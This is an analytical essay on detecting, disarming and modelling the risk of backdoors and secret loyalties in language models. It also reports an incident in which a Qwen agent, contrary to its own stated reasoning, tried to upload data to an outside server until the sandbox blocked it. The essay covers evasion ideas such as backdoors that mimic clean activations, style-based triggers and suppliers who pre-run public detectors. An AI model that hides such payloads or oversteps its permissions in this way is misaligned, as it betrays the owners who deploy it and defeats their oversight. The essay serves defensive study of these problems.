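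$$d=\mathbb E_q\big[h(q,\text{yes})-h(q,\text{no})\big],\qquad s(x)=d\cdot h(x).$$

Building this probe did not require knowing the trigger. On Anthropic's sleeper agents, when an input that would produce the payload was paired with one that wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher in more than 99 percent of pairs. The probe was especially useful for the insecure code, whose flaws were so subtle that a reader needed to know about a particular kind of database attack to spot them.

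The probe can flag a backdoored model only when the input contains a trigger. It would miss the backdoor if the model were tested only on ordinary inputs. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in live use than to inspecting it before release.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues published *Ghost Hunt*, which tested whether a similar direction could disable a backdoor. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Whoever modified these models could also have added a backdoor.

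They built a direction from Anthropic's six questions and used it for steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activity while the model runs:

$$h'(x)=h(x)+\alpha d.$$

In the 16 models tested, the largest with 8 billion parameters, this steering adjustment did no better than random ones. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. Steering also damaged some models' written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests didn't reveal, so a defender could easily underestimate the harm.

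*Ghost Hunt* is consistent with the 2024 result, because detecting a trigger is easier than switching off its effect. A probe can use any difference between triggered and ordinary activity, including a side effect of the backdoor. Steering has to change something the payload depends on, so suppressing a side effect doesn't stop the payload.

Attackers can also train against probes. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors whose activity on triggered inputs matches a clean model's, so a probe has little to detect. It also describes a trigger with no fixed wording, which consists of rewriting the user's request in exaggerated Gen Z slang. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag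 may be enough reason to reject a free model, but it is a weaker basis for accusing a supplier, who can reply that it was a false alarm.

### Asking the model questions

Finding a backdoor is hardest without access to the weights. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting their loyal models to reveal the secret. They asked about it directly, wrote the start of the model's answer, wrote the start of its private reasoning, had it continue plain text, and had it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers per model with each method at each level of knowledge about the loyalty.

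Every method failed when the auditors knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or, more specifically, a secret loyalty. Telling them what activated the loyalty didn't help either. When they knew which politician the model favored, 21 of 450 answers (about 5 percent) from the three main models revealed the loyalty. Direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model revealed it most often, at 17 percent.

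Those percentages understate how much the name helped. Each of the three models gave at least one revealing answer, while the untrained versions gave none, so an auditor who guessed the right beneficiary would have had some evidence against each model. However, the researchers confirmed each case by comparing it with their own description of the loyalty. A real auditor would not have that description and might dismiss a strange answer as an ordinary mistake.

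The loyalty was harder to expose when less of the training data was poisoned. With the politician's name, the auditors got one revealing answer from each of two of the three models trained on this data, and none from the third.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that conducts whole conversations with a model to look for bad behavior. It couldn't reliably distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones until they gave it both the beneficiary and the activation condition. Even then, they had to compare the loyal models with untrained versions to interpret the results. The smallest loyal model gave loyal-looking answers in 40 percent of conversations, but its untrained version did so in 70 percent, because extreme prompts can draw extreme answers from any weak model.

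A better control keeps the questions the same and changes the politician's name. When tested this way with the five simpler methods and full knowledge of the loyalty, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18 percent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent of the time for four others. This gives some support to listing likely beneficiaries and testing each one.

Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search impractical and suggest starting with the most likely candidates. The loyalties they studied were also unusually narrow, and often failed to appear in Petri's conversations even under the right conditions. A broader loyalty would be more useful to an attacker but would give auditors more chances to see it.

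### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

A defender may settle for removing any backdoor without learning whether there was one. In November 2026, the Russian news story *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped") (Antipov, 2026) described three new methods and reported that attack success rates fell from nearly 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent in some tests. Those figures come from the two methods for backdoors planted during fine-tuning. One cleans the small set of weights that fine-tuning added, and the other steers the backdoor into a separate part of the network that the developer can switch off.

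*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, a March paper by Li and Kim (2026), presents a method for removing unknown backdoors. They make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each, and compare these with control copies to find which components change consistently, whatever the trigger and payload. Those components probably help to link triggers with payloads in general, so Li and Kim suppress them in the suspect model and restore its fluency with a little ordinary fine-tuning.

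The approach has to be this broad because, as they found, a model stores several copies of the link, and deleting one would leave the others in place. According to Antipov, the method worked on backdoors that made a model alter the content of its answers, refuse legitimate requests or insert dangerous code.

Its main assumption is that the unknown backdoor uses the same components as the ones the defender plants. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues that backdoors share a mechanism, and it covers both trained backdoors and those edited into the weights. But an attacker might deliberately use parts of the network that ordinary training doesn't change. Microsoft's technique repurposes normally dormant neurons, which a defender who plants test backdoors by training might never affect.

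Other researchers have tried something close to Davidson's suggestion of planting passwords and then training them out. *Backdoor Collapse* describes a method that adds known backdoors to a compromised model, which makes the internal activity produced by the unknown backdoor more like that produced by the known ones. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer normally. The method reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41 percent.

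*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar procedure on agents in 115 experiments. Adding a harmless known backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors, and unlearning the known one then removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36 percent. These results give Davidson's idea some support for simple backdoors, but nobody has shown that it works on a secret loyalty.

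These tests also measure the attack success rate soon after treatment, but the pirate experiments showed that a backdoor can return after it seems to be gone. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded from TrojAI that treatment reduced the threat but that defenders could never be certain a model was clean.

### Is detection getting better?

In late 2026, defenders can recover a working trigger from a language model with billions of parameters, and they can ask a general-purpose agent to look through weights for signs of tampering. They could do neither in 2019. The second ability may matter more in the long run. TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors to each new domain, whereas an agent can write a new detector when someone describes a new attack. These detectors should get better as agents improve.

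AI also makes planting backdoors cheaper, and an AI agent came up with the central idea behind Microsoft's editing technique on its own.

Backdoors and the models that contain them are also changing. Trigger reconstruction works best on fixed phrases, and weight inspection works best on concentrated edits, but researchers have now built backdoors that respond to a writing style and loyalties that depend on what a user believes. Some older methods also work less well on larger models, which have more normal variation that can mask a backdoor.

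No one has run the same benchmark every year, so we can't plot progress on a single scale. The closest evidence is discouraging, because two recent detectors did worse than originally reported when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried them on their own poisoned models. On the Llama models with the fixed phrase, BAIT found 77 percent of the backdoors and ICLScan found 42 percent, compared with 83 percent for the new scanner. ICLScan also needed to know the payload in advance. The new scanner might well lose some of its lead when other people test it on their own backdoors.

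A defender who keeps a copy of the weights can rescan it when a better tool appears, and the attacker can no longer alter that copy. But a malicious supplier can run today's public detectors before release and fix whatever they find, so the tools most likely to surprise it are private ones and those that don't exist yet. Even then, as Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft said (quoted by Pogorelec), "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

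### Would these methods find a real backdoor?

Almost every rate here comes from backdoors that researchers planted, often the same researchers who built the detector. The 39 fixed-phrase models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned themselves all had the same trigger and payload, but differed in base model, training method and random seed. They are good evidence that the scanner can find that backdoor in many models, but much weaker evidence about how many different backdoors it can find.

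TrojAI used a fairer procedure, in which evaluators ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. This guards against tuning a detector to particular models, but not against an attacker who invents a new kind of trigger, since the evaluators still had to choose which kinds to plant. A harder test would give attackers a copy of the detector and enough time to work around it.

Real attackers could also be less skillful than researchers. They might reuse a published trigger or poison far more data than they need, and detectors would then do better against them than in tests. We don't know which error is larger, because there is no collection of real hidden backdoors to test on.

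The tests also use backdoors that later training has not weakened. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned each model at the point in its poisoning where it had learned the training data best, when most of the fixed-phrase backdoors worked nearly every time. A customer may not scan a model until after fine-tuning it, when the attack success rate may have dropped to 10 percent. At that rate, even the correct trigger would produce the payload in only two or three of the scanner's 24 test answers, probably too few for the scanner to flag the model. A customer should therefore scan a model on arrival, before fine-tuning it.

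## How do the chances of detection add up over a model's time in service?

Scanning a model on arrival gives the defender one chance to find a backdoor. Over months in service, the defender gets more chances because people audit the model, monitors check its behavior and better scanners come out. The adversary also gets more chances to use the backdoor, and the owner eventually replaces the model. Nobody has measured how quickly these events happen for backdoored language models, so the rates in the following calculations are illustrative, except for one figure taken from software.

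The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. If a hidden backdoor has a chance $d$ per year of discovery, it stays hidden through a short interval $\Delta t$ with probability of about $1-d\,\Delta t$. Multiplying these probabilities over many short intervals gives $e^{-dt}$ for $t$ years, so

$$P(\text{discovered by time } t)=1-e^{-dt}.$$

The average time to discovery is $1/d$. Ablon and Bogart of RAND used this same constant-hazard model to estimate that privately known software flaws have a mean life of 6.9 years, which gives $d=1/6.9\approx0.145$. At that rate, the chance of discovery is 13.5 percent in the first year, 25 percent within two years and 52 percent within five. A company that replaced its model every year would retire about 86 percent of backdoored models without discovering the backdoor.

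The software rate may be too high for models, because weights are harder to read than code, and because people can search old code for decades, while a model from a fresh pretraining run keeps none of its predecessor's weights. It may instead be too low, because one scanner can check thousands of models, and a coding agent's payload is a command that a monitor can see. The rate must also vary a lot between a private model that three engineers maintain and a public one that millions of people download.

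### Use, discovery and retirement

Discovery has to come before the adversary uses the backdoor, and before erosion or retirement makes the question moot. Let $u$, $d$ and $e$ be the yearly rates of use, discovery, and erosion or retirement. If the rates are constant and independent, the chances of the three events in a short interval are $u\,\Delta t$, $d\,\Delta t$ and $e\,\Delta t$. Whenever the first event happens, the chance that it is use is therefore

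$$\frac{u}{u+d+e}.$$

| Situation | $u$ | $d$ | $e$ | Use first | Discovery first | Erosion or retirement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery at the software rate | 2 | 0.145 | 1 | 64% | 5% | 32% |
| Discovery ten times faster | 2 | 1.45 | 1 | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Replacement four times faster | 2 | 0.145 | 4 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Adversary ten times slower | 0.2 | 0.145 | 1 | 15% | 11% | 74% |

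Even if discovery becomes ten times faster, the adversary still has a 45 percent chance of acting before the defender finds the backdoor. In this example the defender gains more by replacing the model every three months, but only if the replacements don't inherit the backdoor. Most of the defender's successes then come from retiring a model without ever discovering its backdoor.

Retirement also affects users differently. A customer who rents a model loses it when the supplier withdraws it, but people who have downloaded the weights can run them for as long as they like. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next appeared on Hugging Face on August 24, 2026. By late October, people had downloaded it more than three million times (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*), and there were many quantized copies and coding versions. A newer Qwen model won't retire any of these copies. For a copy that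 nobody updates or replaces, $e$ is zero.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the adversary uses the backdoor at a random time. An adversary who uses it on the day of release acts before either of the other two events, whatever their rates, while one who is waiting for a war won't use it until the war starts.

### What waiting costs the adversary

For an adversary who waits until time $T$, what matters is whether the backdoor is still there and still secret:

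$$P(\text{usable at time } T)=e^{-(d+e)T}.$$

With $d=0.145$ and $e=1$, the chance is 32 percent after one year and 10 percent after two. For a downloaded copy that nobody changes, it is still 75 percent after two years.

Waiting can still benefit the adversary if the backdoor becomes more valuable. In the earlier notation, $p(t)$ is the chance that the backdoor is still usable and $v(t)$ is the value of using it. Waiting a year raises the product $p(t)\,v(t)$ only if $v$ grows by a factor of more than $e^{d+e}$. That factor is about 3.1 with yearly replacement and 1.16 without replacement or retraining. If an agent's owner keeps giving it more permissions, the value of using its backdoor could easily rise 16 percent in a year, but the agent would have to gain a great deal of access for that value to triple.

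Dormancy probably lowers $d$ too. An unused backdoor leaves no strange commands in the logs, so a defender can find it only by inspecting the model or setting it off by accident. Using the same discovery rate for dormant and active backdoors therefore exaggerates the adversary's risk from waiting.

### Ten checks are not ten independent chances

A constant hazard rate also assumes that each new check is as likely to succeed as the last one. Suppose instead that half of all backdoors are of a kind that a scanner catches 20 percent of the time, and that it never catches the other half. On the first check, the average chance of success is 10 percent. If ten checks each had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one would succeed with probability

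$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%.$$

The actual figure is

$$0.5\,(1-0.8^{10})\approx 45\%,$$

and however often the defender repeats the check, it never exceeds 50 percent.

After ten clean results, there is a 90 percent chance that a backdoor, if the model has one, is of the kind the scanner can't catch. The eleventh check then has only a 2 percent chance of finding it. The chance falls because the earlier checks have ruled out most of the cases in which the scanner could catch a backdoor, not because the backdoor has become better hidden.

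RAND's data show a hint of the same pattern. If the hazard rate were constant, a mean life of 6.9 years would imply that a quarter of the flaws become public within 2.0 years and another quarter last more than 9.6. The longest-lived quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, close to the prediction, but the first quarter became public within 1.51 years, sooner than predicted, as we would expect if some flaws are easier to find than others.

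A new kind of check is therefore worth much more than a repeat. Suppose that after the ten clean results, the defender tries a different method that catches 30 percent of either kind of backdoor. One use of it is more likely to succeed than unlimited repeats of the old scan, which could find at most the remaining 10 percent. Repeating a scan is even less useful if it always gives the same result on the same weights, since the first run provides all the information.

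### Repeated attempts and the traces they leave

The adversary also gets repeated chances. When the trigger came early in the session, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent still tried to upload the password file in 2 of 100 cases after clean SFT and RL. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 35 independent attempts is $1-0.98^{35}$, or about 51 percent. The study's agents never produced the payload in 100 clean sessions at any point tested during RL, so an owner watching ordinary work would probably have seen no sign of the attack.

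How much the attempts expose the adversary depends on the evidence they leave. A failed attempt may leave only a harmless-looking trigger, but when the payload appears, the agent's transcript contains the command and the network logs may contain the connection.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and, independently, exposes the backdoor with probability $c$. The chance that the adversary succeeds at least once by the time of exposure is

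$$\frac{s}{1-(1-s)(1-c)}.$$

| Chance of exposure per attempt | ASR of 20% | ASR of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 95% |
| 1% | 96% | 67% |
| 5% | 83% | 29% |

Eroding a backdoor's success rate from 20 to 2 percent per attempt barely hurts an adversary who can keep trying at almost no risk. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing the backdoor, the same erosion cuts the adversary's overall chance of success from 83 to 29 percent. Erosion and monitoring together therefore protect more than their separate effects would suggest.

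An adversary who needs a single password file can stop after the first success, and discovery the next day won't undo the theft. Stealing files regularly is riskier because each attempt adds another chance of exposure. If that chance is 1 percent per attempt, discovery comes after 100 attempts on average. By then the adversary has had about 20 successes with an attack success rate of 20 percent, or two with a rate of 2 percent.

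Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because the agent has to issue a command whatever the trigger is. The owner can run the agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have a classifier screen them. In the formula, these checks lower $s$ and raise $c$, because blocking an upload stops it and alerts the owner. Hu and colleagues consider the checks especially helpful against triggers such as a company's own file paths, which the owner can't filter out without making the agent less useful.

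### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

A developer might hope to predict dangerous behavior before releasing a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested.

They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behavior in one response to that query. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe in a single test, but the probability itself still shows how close the model came to misbehaving. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score and find that, among the highest scores, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries above a score $\psi$ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

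$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),\qquad \log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose, for example, that the top 1 percent of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent have at least one in 10,000. Then $-\log p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or two thirds of its earlier value. If the trend continues as a straight line on a log-log plot, each further tenfold step in rarity multiplies $-\log p$ by two thirds again. For the riskiest query in 100,000, it would be about 4.1, an elicitation probability of 1.7 percent. Developers could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries to predict behavior that never occurred during the test.

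Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent of the forecasts were too low. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests.

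The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is the wrong assumption for a hidden trigger. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of including it. A good backdoor leaves the model's behavior on the other queries almost unchanged, so extending the line through their scores predicts what a clean model would do.

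Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that no forecast based only on common inputs can work if scores on those inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They also found this problem with natural user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all 11 language models they tested.

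The proposed remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The training compares forecasts from a small set of inputs with results on a much larger set. This probably wouldn't help against an unknown trigger, because the larger set is unlikely to contain the trigger either.

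Other methods for estimating rare behavior have related limits. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search in stages, each time starting from the prompts that produced the most extreme behavior so far. They multiply the chances of passing each stage to estimate the probability of the rare behavior. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. But they caution that the estimate depends on the distribution of prompts they chose and doesn't show how often the behavior will occur in deployment.

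Searching in stages also requires prompts that partly activate the backdoor, and a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger has none. Backdoors that respond weakly to part of their trigger, as some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' did, might be easier to find.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates only the chance of a harmful output for a query the tester already has. The method samples answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. A defender who had recovered a trigger could use a similar method to measure how much of a faded backdoor remained, without sampling thousands of ordinary answers.

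Jones and colleagues also suggest forecasting from live traffic, which would make the test queries more like the real ones. This could reveal a backdoor once triggers start arriving, but until then live traffic contains no more evidence of a dormant backdoor than a test set does.

### An upload that nobody has explained

In October 2026, a widely used model behaved as if it had a backdoor. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on security tasks from Microsoft. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing, even though it had just written in its reasoning that it would use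 no tools. The sandbox blocked the upload.

Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a correct rule when Cohere ran it again. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester who made 1,000 calls would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance. A service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could produce up to 100 such calls in that week. Cohere ran its test about two months after the model's release, when people had already downloaded the model millions of times.

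Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the command contacted the internal address where cloud servers get temporary access keys. But these percentages don't measure how often the model would start such a command on its own.

Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published a replay of the incident in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Check Point had the model complete the recorded command 64 times, starting just before the destination, and the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). This is evidence against a backdoor with one fixed address, at least in this context. Swapping the order of two download tools in an earlier step also changed how often the model went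 on to use the network.

Wes concludes that the evidence supports an attempted unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor. Both companies' experiments start after the model has begun a command, so neither measures how often it gets that far. Many researchers suspect the behavior is a side effect of training, according to a Ukrainian news story by Сизов (2026), *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*. If Alibaba's practice environments regularly saved files to its own cloud servers, the model could have learned to send files there out of habit. Cohere competes with Alibaba and stands to gain from distrust of foreign open models, but it acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the behavior was deliberate.

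The case shows a weakness in the hazard calculation, which treats discovery as a single moment. People had the weights, a transcript and a suspicious command, but they still couldn't tell whether anyone had planted it. That uncertainty may not matter to an owner at first, because an unexplained upload is reason enough to restrict the agent's network access. It matters more when the owner is deciding whether to trust the supplier's other models.

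There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a hostile, hidden backdoor in a language model that people were using. AISLE, which sells protection against backdoored models, writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that they have "already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration in which someone uploaded an altered model to a public site. The developers of the Gaperon models, which *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies, openly planted harmless triggers in them for research. The text that Pliny the Liberator reportedly got into DeepSeek R1's training data comes closer, though he publishes his tricks.

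The lack of confirmed cases could mean that there are few backdoors or that people are bad at finding them. Suppose 20 deployed models had each contained a backdoor for one year. At the software rate of discovery, the chance that nobody would have found any of them is $e^{-0.145\times20}$, or about 5.5 percent. At a tenth of that rate, it is 75 percent. The record is therefore evidence about the number of backdoors multiplied by the rate of discovery, but it isn't enough to estimate either one separately.

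### Examining a model after it retires

Retirement stops the adversary from using that copy, but a defender who has kept the weights can go on searching. This could matter a great deal if detection improves. Suppose the discovery rate starts at 0.145 and doubles every year. The chance of discovery by year $t$ becomes

$$1-\exp\!\left[-\frac{0.145}{\ln 2}\,(2^t-1)\right].$$

| Years since release | Constant rate | Rate doubles every year |
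|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.9% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 99.8% |

The improvement makes little difference over one year of service but a very large difference over five. A company that deletes a model's weights when it retires the model gives up nearly all of the benefit. But the last figure is far too high if there are some backdoors that no new tool can detect. If half of them were undetectable, the chance of discovery could never exceed 50 percent.

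Detection methods also improve in jumps. In February 2026, Microsoft published a method for recovering triggers, and in November it showed that AI agents can spot edited neurons. A model that passed its checks that January could have had two new kinds of test by the end of the year, while running an old test a third time would have added little.

The owner may not be able to tell from the weights alone whether anyone used the backdoor, and would also need logs of what the agent read and did. Check Point could replay the Qwen incident because it had both the public weights and the recorded command. After finding a trigger, the owner could search old logs for it to learn which machines were involved and which passwords to replace.

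A late discovery does not recover a stolen file. If the discovery comes in the third year and the owner deletes logs after 90 days, the safest course is to treat every password the retired agent could read as stolen. Keeping logs longer is also risky, because an agent's transcripts may contain the passwords and source code the adversary wanted. A customer that rents a model can keep its own logs but not the weights, so any later examination of the model depends on the supplier.
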